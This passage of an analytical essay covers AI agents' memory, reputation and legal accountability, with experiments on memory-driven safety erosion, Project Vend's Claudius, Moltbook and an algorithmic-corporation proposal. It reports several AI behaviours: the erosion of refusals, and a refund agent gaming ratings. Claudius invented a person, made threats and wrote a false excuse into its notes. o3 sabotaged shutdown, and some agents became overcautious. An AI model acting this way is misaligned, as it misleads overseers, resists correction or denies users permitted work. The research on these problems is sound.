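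*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) reports a larger effect in a programming agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B. After the agent drew lessons from three rounds of ordinary software repairs, its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4 to 54.4 percent, and the share of requests for which it successfully produced harmful code rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent.

In another of their experiments, a simulated customer-service agent dealt with 100 customers in turn. Its conduct on ten test questions was stable until round 60, when it suddenly collapsed. According to the logs, the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. It then began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings. This is a single simulated history, but it illustrates how a stored reward can do the reverse of what guilt does, because the agent's memory recorded something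 it should not have done as a success.

### Memories written to mislead

Shao and colleagues also tested seven models with memories they had written by hand rather than ones the agents had accumulated. They inserted 40 sets of past experiences in which a shortcut had earned good feedback. In one set, past patients had responded well to reassurance, and the agent then advised a person with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. Leading models took the harmful shortcut in more than 60 percent of cases, compared with none when they had no memory. This test measures how easily a biased record misleads a model, but not how often such records arise.

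In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied deliberately misleading memories more systematically. They mixed sound advice with subtly flawed advice, such as a story about coffee curing a headache, and asked 108 questions on subjects including health, finance and privacy. Each test had three rounds, and the agent's answers went into its memory after each round. In some versions, a simulated user also praised risky answers and complained about cautious ones.

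The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers in the third round. The last two columns are for agents that could correct their own memories and search the web.

| Model | No memory | Misleading memory | Misleading memory, biased user | Correction tools | Correction tools, biased user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.2 | 55.0 | 80.0 | 14.0 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 64.8 | 79.6 | 84.4 | 25.9 | 41.7 |
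| Qwen3-32B | 66.7 | 89.8 | 94.4 | 76.0 | 82.4 |

The misleading memories alone did not make the agents steadily worse from round to round. Gemini's rate fell from 67 percent in the first round to 55 percent in the third. With the biased user, it rose from 66 to 80 percent. The misleading memories did much of their harm immediately, while the user's approval made the agents worse over time.

### Lessons that made agents safer

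Memory did not always make agents less safe. With correction tools, Gemini gave fewer unsafe answers than it did without memory, but the agents without memory could not search the web, so search may explain much of the difference. Xie and colleagues also tested agents on office tasks in which other software returned misleading or sensitive information. A simple memory made little difference on these tasks, but A-MEM, a more structured memory that links related notes, lowered Qwen3-32B's failure rate in the third round from 89.2 to 72.3 percent. The memory contained both correct and flawed procedures, and better organisation may have helped the model find the correct ones. A-MEM gave no such benefit on the advice questions.

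When Zhao and colleagues let agents store their refusals of harmful requests, the agents' unsafe behaviour rose much less, but they also completed fewer harmless tasks.

Liang and colleagues found a similar excess of caution. In one experiment, users described failing an exam or having some other setback because nobody had pointed out their errors, and the agents noted that these users wanted rigorous criticism. This is close to the lesson guilt is supposed to teach, that an agent should take more care after someone is harmed. Opus 4.7 then found faults in about 60 percent of sound arguments, up from about 1 percent, and Fable 5 did so in 54 percent.

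One remedy is to store each lesson together with its limits. *Membrane* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety filter that pairs each harmful request in its memory with a similar but harmless one. The filter's accuracy improved with use on 11 of 12 streams of new attacks. In a separate test with its memory frozen, it wrongly blocked 7 to 14 percent of harmless agent tasks, compared with 28 to 53 percent for earlier filters with memory. However, the filter is separate from the agent it protects, so it resembles a supervisor more than a conscience.

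The clearest case of agents improving through their own experience comes from simulated housework. Sima, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety*, gave household agents a set of safety rules, such as keeping flammable objects away from heat. When an agent's next step would break a rule, the software gave it a stored lesson on how to handle the hazard and still finish the task. After each task, a program checked the agent's actions against the rules and used both successes and failures to refine the lessons. The system raised the rate of safely completed tasks by 30.3 percent for one small model. That figure reflects the combined effect of the fixed rules and the lessons, so the lessons may account for only part of it.

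Checking lessons before saving them seems to matter in other settings too. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) describes lessons that helped agents with similar tasks but harmed their performance on others. Testing lessons before storing them caught some of the harmful ones, and narrowing their scope repaired some of those. Warning the agent is a weaker safeguard. When Shao and colleagues told their programming agent to treat memories as references and decide for itself, its refusal rate rose from 54.4 to 66.9 percent, still far below the original 99.4.

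In the household system, the lessons improved because a program compared the agent's conduct with a standard independent of the agent's own success. Guilt is supposed to give people such a standard internally. In Baumeister's account, people remember a wrong together with a bad feeling, even if the act succeeded. If an agent saves whatever worked, its memories don't record that an act was wrong unless something else adds that information.

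Memory could supply it through revision. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of an agent with a note to retry failed tasks with a shorter plan. The agent learns from repeated failures that it has been using people's accounts without their consent, and it changes the note to require confirmation first. None of these experiments quite tests that sequence, in which an agent wrongs someone, records the wrong, and later has the chance to do it again. The snapshot method would suit such a test well, since researchers could compare an agent's honesty on the same expense claims before and after its memory included a padded claim of its own.

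### Weights that change in use

All the agents with memory described so far had fixed weights. In continual learning, the weights themselves keep changing as the system works. Shao and colleagues write such updates in a general form, which for the weights alone becomes

$$\theta_{i+1} = f(\theta_i, \tau_i, r_i)$$

Here $\theta_i$ stands for the weights before task $i$, $\tau_i$ for the record of what the agent did, and $r_i$ for the feedback it received. The function $f$ typically makes rewarded actions a little more likely next time.

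This would be much closer to a real habit than a stored note is. If an agent earned a reward each time it attached a receipt to a claim, each reward would make it slightly more likely to attach a receipt to the next claim. The agent would need no record of the earlier claims, just as H.M. needed no memory of his practice, and deleting a file would not remove the habit.

The same weights serve every task, so a change that improves one skill can damage another. Researchers call a severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting. It is one side of the stability-plasticity dilemma, in which making a system easier to change helps it learn but can also make it lose what it learned before.

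Shao and colleagues looked for such losses in models that had trained themselves. Some of these models invented programming problems and learned by solving them. All of them became less safe, although the problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. When the researchers tracked two of the models over 200 training steps, safety declined gradually rather than collapsing suddenly, as it had in the refund agent. A short round of safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe answers from 59.5 to 62.75 percent, still below its original level.

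After an agent learned to operate a computer by practising on its own failures, it followed harmful instructions it had previously refused and clicked on fraudulent websites it had previously avoided.

These results come mostly from small models, and the training rewarded them for completing tasks, not for behaving well. They show that good conduct can wear away when nothing in the training maintains it, much as people's habits can lapse. The experiments did not test whether rewarding honest work would build a lasting habit of honesty in a deployed agent.

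Keeping the weights fixed does not avoid the dilemma altogether. Ding and colleagues point out that it reappears in memory stored outside the weights. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, warn that agents which rewrite their own memories may gradually entrench poor routines. One safeguard in their proposal is to let old memories fade, using a formula from earlier work:

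$$w(\Delta\tau) = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{\Delta\tau}{\eta}\right)^{\kappa}\right)$$

The weight $w$ of a memory falls with the time $\Delta\tau$ since the agent last retrieved it. The constant $\eta$ sets the time scale of the decline, and $\kappa$ sets its shape. The agent discards or archives a memory whose weight falls below a threshold. This would remove stale addresses and expired permissions, but it could also remove a lesson about invented dinners if the subject had not come up for a year, when a twinge of guilt would be most useful to an employee.

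An operator can read an agent's notes and remove a bad lesson. A bad lesson in the weights is harder to find, and restoring an earlier copy of the weights would also undo everything useful the agent had learned since.

Much would depend on whether the instances kept sharing their weights. If a company trained one set of weights on the experience of a thousand instances, a lesson from one padded claim could reach all of them, but so could a bad habit. If each agent had its own changing weights, its dispositions would come to reflect its own past, as an employee's do. The company could no longer rely on ten thousand trial claims to predict how every copy would behave, and would have to retest each agent as it learned.

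## Long-running agents among customers and peers: Project Vend, OpenClaw and Moltbook

The agents in those experiments had memories but hardly any acquaintances. Other agents have worked under one name for weeks or months, among people or other agents who could recognise them, complain about them and bring up their past conduct. These deployments had no control group, such as a second shop run by an agent that kept no notes, so the records are only suggestive evidence of why an agent broke its own rule.

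### A shop in Anthropic's office

For about a month in the spring of 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office under the name Claudius. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, partnered with Anthropic on the project and sent people to restock the shelves. Claudius's instructions were to make a profit, and they included a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

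The shop's full history was too long for the context window, so Claudius had tools for keeping notes on things like its balance and expected cash flow. It chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack, the office's messaging service. Nearly all the customers worked for Anthropic, and they immediately tried to get Claudius to misbehave.

Claudius turned down orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances. It was much less careful with money, and the shop ran at a loss. It priced metal cubes below cost, gave a tungsten cube away, and for a while told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which sells online for $15, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind.

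### The blue blazer

On 31 March, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with somebody called Sarah at Andon Labs. When a real employee pointed out that no such person existed, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. It also claimed to have signed its contract in person at the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family. The next morning it promised to deliver orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff objected that a language model cannot wear clothes, Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

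By then it was 1 April, and Claudius's notes soon described a meeting with security that never took place. According to the notes, Claudius learned there that someone had modified it to believe it was a person, as an April Fool's joke. Claudius gave this explanation to its baffled colleagues and went back to running the shop.

Anthropic does not know what set off the episode or how Claudius recovered. Its report mentions no attempt to recreate the episode, whereas Fraile Navarro explained the case of the agent called Paul by recreating it. The false note is a problem for any account of guilt that relies on agent memory, because an agent is supposed to be able to learn what it did from its stored notes, and Claudius's notes contained a false excuse. People can also remember their own conduct too favorably, but they seldom have a written record that supports the false memory.

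### The discounts that came back

Claudius offered Anthropic employees a 25 percent discount. When one of them pointed out that employees made up 99 percent of its customers, Claudius called this an excellent point. After more discussion, it announced that it would simplify its prices and stop issuing discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

Claudius may simply have forgotten its decision. Anthropic says that learning and memory were substantial challenges in this phase, and its account doesn't mention whether Claudius had saved the decision in its notes. But forgetting would explain only why Claudius went back on its announcement, not why an agent instructed to make a profit gave discounts so readily in the first place.

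Claudius also had little reason to refuse discounts. A shopkeeper who gives away the profits has less to live on, but nothing happened to Claudius as its balance fell, and the threat of bankruptcy was only a sentence in its instructions. Guilt might not have helped either. People mostly feel guilty about harming someone they are close to, and Claudius was talking to a customer who wanted a discount. An agent that gave weight to that customer's welfare would have had more reason to say yes. The witnesses to the announcement were also customers, and they gained when Claudius went back on it. Few people in the office therefore had any reason to hold Claudius to its word, unlike Alan in Mahr and Csibra's example, who has good reason to hold Susan to her promise.

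Anthropic speculates that training as a helpful assistant made Claudius far too willing to agree to requests. This would explain why Claudius agreed with an employee who argued against discounts and also with others who asked for them. Claudius may also have made the announcement because it was agreeing with whoever was talking.

The refusals of harmful orders also point to training. Claudius refused requests for dangerous substances but gave in to requests for discounts, although it had the same notes, the same customers and nothing to lose in either case. The comparison is imperfect because a rule learned in training needs no note, while the resolution about discounts existed only in Claudius's records, if it was recorded at all. Researchers could measure how much this difference mattered by asking fresh instances for the same discount and giving half of them a note of the announcement.

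### Better records and a lenient manager

The shop's second phase makes forgetting look less important. In Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025), Claudius ran on newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then Sonnet 4.5. It had a database for tracking customers and orders, could always see what it had paid for each item, and could set itself reminders. Another agent, Seymour Cash, managed it, setting its targets and deciding on its requests to give customers lenient terms. The business expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks became rare.

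After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80 percent and giveaways by half. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up the whole price of an item. Cash denied more than a hundred requests for leniency and approved about eight times as many. Forgetting a rule about discounts can hardly explain this, because the agents followed that rule fairly well and were generous in other ways instead. Cash was also a poor check on Claudius because both ran on the same model and shared many weaknesses.

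One of the most effective changes was a procedure that required Claudius to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before answering a request for a new product. Anthropic compares such procedures to institutional memory. They also work somewhat like habits, since the request triggers the check, although the people running the project supplied the procedure.

Too much changed at once to tell how much the improved memory contributed. The customers had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals after months of doing so.

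People could correct the agents on the spot. Claudius and Cash were ready to agree a contract fixing the price of onions for January until a staff member told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Cash cancelled it and apologised. Claudius dropped the idea of hiring a security officer at $10 an hour when somebody pointed out that it had no authority to employ anyone.

People could also mislead the agents. During a vote on the new manager's name, one employee convinced Claudius without evidence that a whole part of the company had backed a particular name. Claudius ended up announcing that a staff member called Mihir was the new chief executive. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* manipulated an AI-run vending machine into giving away its entire stock. Being known to the people around it will not keep such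 an agent honest if they are trying to cheat it.

### A forgotten handbook and a shelf of mistakes

Andon Labs has since put agents in charge of larger businesses, which have run for months in public view. An agent called Luna has managed Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, since April 2026, with a budget of $100,000. Luna wrote the staff handbook, which called for a formal written warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), the handbook had "disappeared" from Luna's memory, and the agent forgave the lateness for weeks. Andon Labs then told Luna to search its memory for the guidelines and to think about whether the employee was the right fit. In August, Luna recommended dismissing the employee.

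Luna first recommended a formal warning and then dismissal, according to Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, as Stan (2026) explains in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. The employee confirmed the dismissal to Pirate Wires.

Forgetting explains more here than it does in Claudius's case, because Luna acted once it had found the rule. But Andon Labs' message both pointed to the handbook and hinted at an answer. When the company replayed the situation with other models, the most advanced ones reached the same verdict and weaker ones hesitated more, so the choice of model matters. Separating the effects of the handbook and the hint would take further replays with each one alone.

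The Star says Luna was Claude Opus 4.8, while Stan says it was Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both could be right if Andon Labs switched models after the shop opened, in which case Luna may have enforced a rule that a different model wrote.

In *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's voice from the shop's thirteenth day, the agent welcomes having a real lease, real employees and "real consequences". Those consequences fall on other people. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs signed the lease, employs the staff and guarantees their pay. The company also bears the shop's losses.

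Another of the company's agents, Mona, manages a café in Stockholm. It lost 93.8 percent of its starting 300,000 kronor in under three months, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026). Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that by November the café still made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in.

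Mona's colleagues remember its mistakes. Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs's account of Mona ordering 120 eggs for a café without a stove and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas eventually set up a "Hall of Shame", a shelf where customers can see Mona's odder purchases. A human manager would probably be embarrassed and order more carefully, but Mona might never learn of the shelf, or might treat it as one more fact about the café.

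Andon Labs also publishes results from agents that start their own businesses. Its *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists one called Same Day Funeral Programs, which made two sales and lost $503. These figures measure commercial success, which is a poor guide to whether an agent keeps its rules, since Claudius could have made more money by being less honest.

### What lasts for an agent on Moltbook

In controlled tests, OpenClaw agents leaked more credentials as their memories grew. OpenClaw was first released in November 2025, according to *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026). On 28 January 2026, Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a forum where AI agents such as OpenClaw's post, comment and vote, while people are only supposed to watch. The site claimed 1.5 million registered agents within 72 hours, according to *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research*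 (2026).

Several things can link one visit to the next.

| What lasts | Where it is | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the agent's character and principles | Files on the owner's machine | Edits to the files |
| Notes from earlier sessions, if there is a memory file | Files on the owner's machine | Edits by the agent or the owner |
| Name, posts, comments and karma (a score based on votes) | Moltbook | New posts and other agents' votes |
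| Instructions for each visit | Moltbook's server | Whoever runs the site |

The character file contains principles such as "earn trust through competence", which an agent can read about itself at every session whether or not it has earned anyone's trust. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) explains that the memory file is optional and usually lacks a full record of what the agent has read. An agent could therefore receive a sharp reply and have no record of it at the next visit, unless it saved a note or went back to the thread. RepuNet's agents, by contrast, keep a record of how others judge them.

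A low karma score has no obvious downside for the agent either. According to *Form Without Function* (2026), a scheduler starts a round of recurring tasks every 30 minutes by default. The agent then downloads a list of steps from Moltbook and follows it, checking the feed and perhaps commenting or posting. *Form Without Function* finds no reward and no functional motive for taking part.

Moltbook later introduced restrictions on new agents, a little like the dues that Friedman and Resnick proposed for newcomers. But agents don't have to link their accounts to a human operator, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026). So an owner whose agent had a bad reputation could presumably register another.

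Most agents on Moltbook probably never became well known enough to get a bad reputation. The homepage once showed more than 2.8 million agents but only about 1.5 million posts, so over a million accounts cannot have started a thread. There was also very little conversation in the first three days. Riegler and Gautam collected 19,802 posts and only 2,812 comments from that period, so at least 85 percent of the posts in their data had no comments. By the time the homepage showed the figures above, there were about eight comments per post.

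### Whose posts they are, and whether criticism works

An agent's name on a post does not show that the agent acted on its own. Even when the model chooses the words, the owner has configured the agent and installed the software that connects it to Moltbook, and the site has supplied the steps it follows. An owner can also tell the agent what to post, and anyone with its access key could presumably submit text written by hand. A researcher reading Moltbook cannot see the files on the owner's machine and so cannot easily tell these cases apart, which makes even a moving confession weak evidence that an agent regrets anything.

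The timing of a post is a partial clue to what prompted it. Posts that arrive at half-hour intervals probably come from the scheduler, while an irregular burst may follow a person's request. But even a scheduled post can carry out an instruction the owner left in a file.

Agents, or at least their accounts, criticise one another. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, studied how agents share risky instructions and enforce norms without human moderators. They report "selective social regulation", in which agents police some posts and let others pass. Evidence of this kind about the critics does not establish that the agents they criticise behave any differently the next time.

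The study's data come from an archive that records Moltbook without intervening and keeps dated snapshots. Researchers could use the same archive to track agents that posted risky instructions and compare those that were criticized with those that got no reply. If the criticized agents later posted fewer such instructions, the criticism might be the reason. But an owner might instead have read the thread and rewritten the agent's files, which would look the same from outside.

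Criticism did change an older program, ClueBot, which judges whether edits to Wikipedia are vandalism. Editors challenged its decisions publicly for weeks, and its developers refined its rules, limited its authority and created formal ways to appeal, according to the University of Colorado Boulder (2026). The complaints worked because they reached people who could rewrite the program, whereas a complaint about an agent on Moltbook reaches its owner only if the owner is reading.

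## A proposal to give AI agents a lasting legal identity and assets to lose

A complaint about an AI agent changes little unless it reaches somebody who can retrain the agent, rewrite its files or make it pay. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose that the law guarantee payment by placing agents inside registered companies, so that victims would have a legal entity to sue and courts would have assets to seize.

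### Which AI did it

The three scholars begin with a story set in 2030. A user lets an AI agent, a future version of Claude, speed up a slow internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults a GPT model, sends out a group of small Qwen agents and coordinates with the household's Alexa. Three months later, two FBI agents come to the door because the house has been using a defence contractor's network without authorisation. By then the Qwen agents no longer exist, and the decision seems to trace back to a version of Claude that nobody recognises.

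It is hard even to say how many agents took part. The eighteen Claudes might count as one agent because they started out identical, or as eighteen because each had its own task and memory. Agents built on different companies' models can cooperate so closely that they act as one. An operator can also replace an agent's parts one by one, or copy it together with its notes, and two such copies have an equal claim to the same recorded past. Watching the copies does not settle whether they are one agent, since two of them can act alike while pursuing different goals.

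Arbel and colleagues use the term "thin identity" for the link between an AI's action and the person behind it. Banks establish something similar when they check who their customers are. "Thick identity", which is harder to establish, requires sorting AIs into lasting units, each with a coherent set of goals, so that a penalty falls on the unit that did the harm.

Their example of twins shows why the units have to match the goals. Betty misbehaves, but everyone blames Anna. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not restrain her. If instead both twins are satisfied as long as either gets what she wants, Anna can confess to everything while Betty keeps misbehaving, and the only way to deter them is to punish both. A thousand copies of a model might resemble either pair of twins, and a court that guessed wrong might deter none of them.

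Arbel and colleagues argue that thin identity is not enough because people cannot control everything their agents do. They compare an agent to a Walmart employee who commits murder. Walmart may deserve some blame if it hired carelessly, but the employee could have prevented the murder simply by not committing it.

### A company that AI agents run

The proposed company is an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. People own it and must disclose their ownership, but AI agents run it. It can hold property, sign contracts and appear in court under its own name. One agent starts with a secret digital key that gives it full control, and that agent can issue tokens that grant other agents limited permissions. One copy might get permission to inspect a network but not change it, and another to spend up to $100. A bank or supplier checks these credentials against a public register before dealing with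 the agent.

Anything an agent does with a valid token counts as the company's act. The company cannot defend itself by arguing that a copy went beyond its job, as an ordinary employer sometimes can with an employee. Nobody has to work out how many agents were involved.

Thick identity is then supposed to emerge without anyone having to look for it. The argument rests on Arbel and colleagues' resource constraint thesis, which holds that an agent needs resources to achieve almost any goal, and above all needs computing power to run. An agent that controls a company's assets therefore has reason to protect them. It will give wide permissions only to agents that share its goals, and narrow ones to the rest. Companies whose agents work against one another will run out of money and close. Those that survive should behave like single agents with stable goals and obey the law because breaking it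 is expensive.

### What careless copies would cost

Suppose a company of this kind, Tally, prepares expense claims for other firms. It handles 10,000 claims a month for $2 each and pays $1.20 a claim for computing. Its managing agent lets every copy submit claims freely. One claim in a thousand contains an invented dinner, and each invented dinner costs Tally $1,500 in repayments, legal fees and damages. The managing agent could instead let copies draft claims but not submit them, and have a second copy check each draft against the receipts. The check costs 30 cents a claim and catches nine out of ten invented dinners.

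| Per month | Copies submit freely | Second copy checks |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Computing for the claims | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Checks | $0 | $3,000 |
| Invented dinners that get through | 10 | 1 |
| Cost of those dinners | $15,000 | $1,500 |
| Profit or loss | −$7,000 | $3,500 |

If Tally starts with $20,000, the careless version runs out of money in its third month, while the careful version grows. The managing agent therefore has a reason to restrict the copies, even if none of them has any record of an earlier dinner. If it doesn't restrict them, Tally closes and its customers go to a company with better procedures.

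Tally lasts, and it has a registered name, a record of signed actions, a reputation among customers and $20,000 to lose. These give it a rough version of each of the four supports, while a copy that runs for one claim may have none of the four.

However, the example assumes that every invented dinner comes to light. In general, the check saves money only if

$$k < d\,p\,s\,L$$

where $k$ is the cost of checking a claim, $d$ is the share of invented dinners that clients discover and pursue, $p$ is the share of claims that contain one, $s$ is the share of those that the check catches, and $L$ is the cost to Tally of each one that clients pursue. With the figures above, $d$ must be more than about 22 percent. If fewer dinners come to light, an agent that protected only Tally's money would stop checking.

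A court could respond by raising the penalty. At $15,000 per dinner, the check would be worthwhile even if only about 2 percent of such dinners were discovered. But Tally has only $20,000, so it could not pay the penalty for two dinners, and a penalty that a company cannot pay does not deter it any further.

### Whether the agents would protect the money

Arbel and colleagues expect readers to object that AI agents don't want or fear anything. They reply that an agent only has to act as if it were pursuing a goal and recognise that it needs resources to reach it. This reply has some support from experiments in which language-model agents changed their behaviour in response to the size of a sanction, regardless of what the researchers called it.

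The proposal works best for Tally's managing agent, if that agent aims to keep the company in business. A copy that prepares one claim will finish long before Tally goes bankrupt. Even an agent with a longer job may fail to protect its funds, as Claudius did when it first ran the office shop.

It is also unclear what an agent treats as itself. Arbel and colleagues imagine two copies of Claude with a shared budget, one told to book a flight to Istanbul and the other a flight to Copenhagen. They might cooperate, or each might try to spend the money first. Some goals are indexical, meaning the agent counts them as achieved only if it achieves them itself, so even an exact copy is a competitor.

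Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research on OpenAI's 2025 model o3 and other models as evidence that some models may extend their concern to copies of themselves. In the first round, o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when Palisade warned them in the prompt that the computer held their only copy. But Palisade also told them in the same prompt that they would never run again, so the increase may have had nothing to do with copies.

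Selection among companies could work even if no agent protected the money, much as low-scoring strategies died out in the guilt simulations. But it favours profitable companies, which are not always honest. If few invented dinners are discovered, a company that skips the checks can charge less than Tally and take its customers. Selection may also leave the models unchanged. When a company closes, only its permissions and procedures disappear, because other companies still use the weights its agents ran on. Arbel and colleagues expect users to learn which models manage companies well, which would also put some pressure on developers.

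### Emptying the company and starting another

An agent that tried to protect Tally's money might still fail, because the owner can take the money out. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that an owner who disliked an agent's goals might pay out all the assets as dividends and wind up the company. They suggest that the owner of a successful company might prefer to give the agents a kind of salary by letting them spend some of the assets on their own goals. But many owners would presumably rather switch to a model that works without a salary.

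An owner could also empty the company to escape a lawsuit. Suppose Tally's owner withdraws the $20,000 when the first complaints arrive, lets the company fail and opens another with the same model and notes. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) compare similar evasion by AI agents to a "phoenix company", which carries on an old business without its liabilities. They attribute the problem to a lack of "identity friction", since an agent can obtain new credentials much more easily than a person can change their body and relationships to avoid a penalty.

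Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, under which owners normally lose no more than they have invested. They point out that courts can already make owners pay more if a company had too little capital or was a cover for fraud, or if the owner mixed its money with their own. They also think the cost of registering and funding each company will discourage owners from opening thousands of them. A minimum capital requirement would work much like the deposits in markets of anonymous agents.

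Nearly all of these safeguards act on the owner. A court could recognise the second company as a replacement for Tally mainly because the register lists the same person as the owner of both. Thick identity therefore depends heavily on thin identity, and an owner who registers under somebody else's name could defeat both.

### Deterrence without guilt

Deterrence restrains Tally. The employee stayed honest after inventing the dinner, even though nobody noticed. If Tally invents a dinner and nobody notices, it loses none of its assets, so they give it no reason to avoid doing it again.

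The proposal helps slightly more with identity. Arbel and colleagues suggest that agents might develop goals about their own company, so that the "I" in "I want to make users happy" would refer to the company. Developers could encourage this by training agents as parts of such companies. The agents would then resemble employees who identify with their firm. But loyal employees sometimes cheat for their firm, so such loyalty is a poor substitute for a self-image as an honest person.

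### Argentina's bill on automated companies

On 29 May 2026, President Javier Milei's government sent Argentina's Congress a bill to create companies run by AI agents. Such a company would have to declare its automation in its charter, include the word "Automatizada" in its name, and answer with its assets for harm that its agents cause. In *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib approve of the liability rule but object that the bill provides no digital keys and no register of owners, so a victim might never find out which company's agents did the harm.

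*Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill requires a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability. *Argentina, nella riforma Milei società gestite dall’AI con responsabilità limitata* (Il Sole 24 Ore, 2026) instead describes limited liability, which might apply to investors other than the promoter. Unlimited liability would make it much harder to empty a company and escape its debts, because the promoter would still owe them, but it would not help a victim who could not tell which company to sue.

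In June, the deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, told the Senate that there was no reason to think such companies would be less safe (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). The bill then stalled until committee debate resumed in August (Ybarra, 2026, *Senado*). Later that month, the government decided to amend it after objections, mainly to the part on automated companies (El Día, *Reformar las reformas*). It was still a bill on 2 October (Abel, 2026, *Milei y el proyecto para crear empresas dirigidas por IA*), so its final terms may differ from those above.

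The historian Yuval Noah Harari attacked the plan days after Milei defended it in the *Financial Times*. According to Arbel and colleagues, Harari warns that corporate personhood would give AI a master key to financial, economic and political systems. They reply that AI agents are entering those systems anyway, and that the choice is between anonymous agents and agents with registered names and assets that a court can reach. They see personhood with registration, disclosure and revocable credentials as a way to control AI agents.

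This is a good answer to the worry that nobody could hold the agents to account, but a weaker one to the worry about power, since a company can grow rich and influential without breaking any law. Arbel and colleagues say elsewhere that voters could tax such companies, limit their size or keep them out of critical sectors. They also consider an agent that behaves well only until it has enough resources to misbehave, and suggest that other companies with a stake in the legal order would help resist it. That assumes those companies' agents do not share its fault, which is far from certain if many run on the same few models.

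### Developers and operators

A court could instead hold the developer responsible for its model line, the series of models it releases under one name, such as Claude. Arbel and colleagues note that the Claude that Anthropic aligns could mean the base model, each customised version or each conversation. But the line is clearly better suited to correcting mistakes, because its developer can retrain it. Leibo and colleagues add that base models are expensive to train and come from a few identifiable companies, so their developers are easy to find.

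A developer may also see patterns that nobody else can. If a model pads one claim in 10,000, a firm that files 1,000 claims a month will see one about every ten months and may dismiss it as a fluke. Ten million claims across many firms would include about a thousand padded ones, which the developer could detect if the firms reported them. The developer can then record the fault and change every later model, although those models will not remember the padded claims.

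However, the fault may lie elsewhere. Leibo and colleagues compare blame to the credit assignment problem in machine learning, which involves working out which part of a system caused an error in order to change the right part. One agent may combine a base model from one company, further training from another and data from a third. If Tally's copies invent dinners because a stored note reads "receipts not needed", the operator could delete the note in a minute, which would be faster than retraining the model.

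The operator controls the notes and instructions, and usually has money and a reputation to lose. Leibo and colleagues doubt that this is enough. An operator may escape liability by arguing that it could not foresee what the agent did, hide behind shell companies, or die while the agent keeps earning enough to pay for its own servers.

Leibo and colleagues draw on maritime law for agents without an owner. A court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay for the harm it caused, because the owner may be far away or impossible to identify. This does not require anyone to believe that the ship is conscious. The comparison is imperfect because an arrested ship cannot keep sailing, while seizing one copy of a program leaves the others running. An agent's money and registration are better targets, and Leibo and colleagues propose letting courts seize both.

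Arbel and colleagues argue that penalizing an agent's owner deters nothing if the owner could not practicably have prevented the harm. That seems too strong. An owner who has to pay for every invented dinner, foreseeable or not, still has a reason to choose a more reliable model or let agents handle fewer claims.

### Roles instead of individuals

Leibo and colleagues regard personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can take apart and reassemble. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 without claiming that it was conscious. An AI agent could similarly have some responsibilities without the right to vote.

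The paper describes two ways to organise responsibility among agents. The individualist way gives each agent a permanent identifier and penalises the one that did wrong, much as the algorithmic corporation does with companies. The relational way, loosely inspired by Confucian role ethics, identifies an agent by its relationships, for example as the supervisee of one agent, the colleague of two more and a member of an organisation. An agent without such relationships could not legally do business.

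If a copy in a relational system invented a dinner, investigators would ask which supervisor failed to catch it and which colleagues neglected their duty to watch the copy. The copy would face the most severe penalty, but its supervisor might lose some powers, its colleagues might go on probation, and future agents from the same source might face closer scrutiny.

This suits short-lived copies fairly well, because a role can outlast the copy that fills it. When a copy working as claims preparer ends, the post, its supervisor and its record remain. This arrangement is closer to standing among peers than anything in the algorithmic corporation is. But it works only if supervisors can notice mistakes and respond to penalties, and Seymour Cash's leniency with Claudius suggests that some will not.

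### Agents that refuse to break the law

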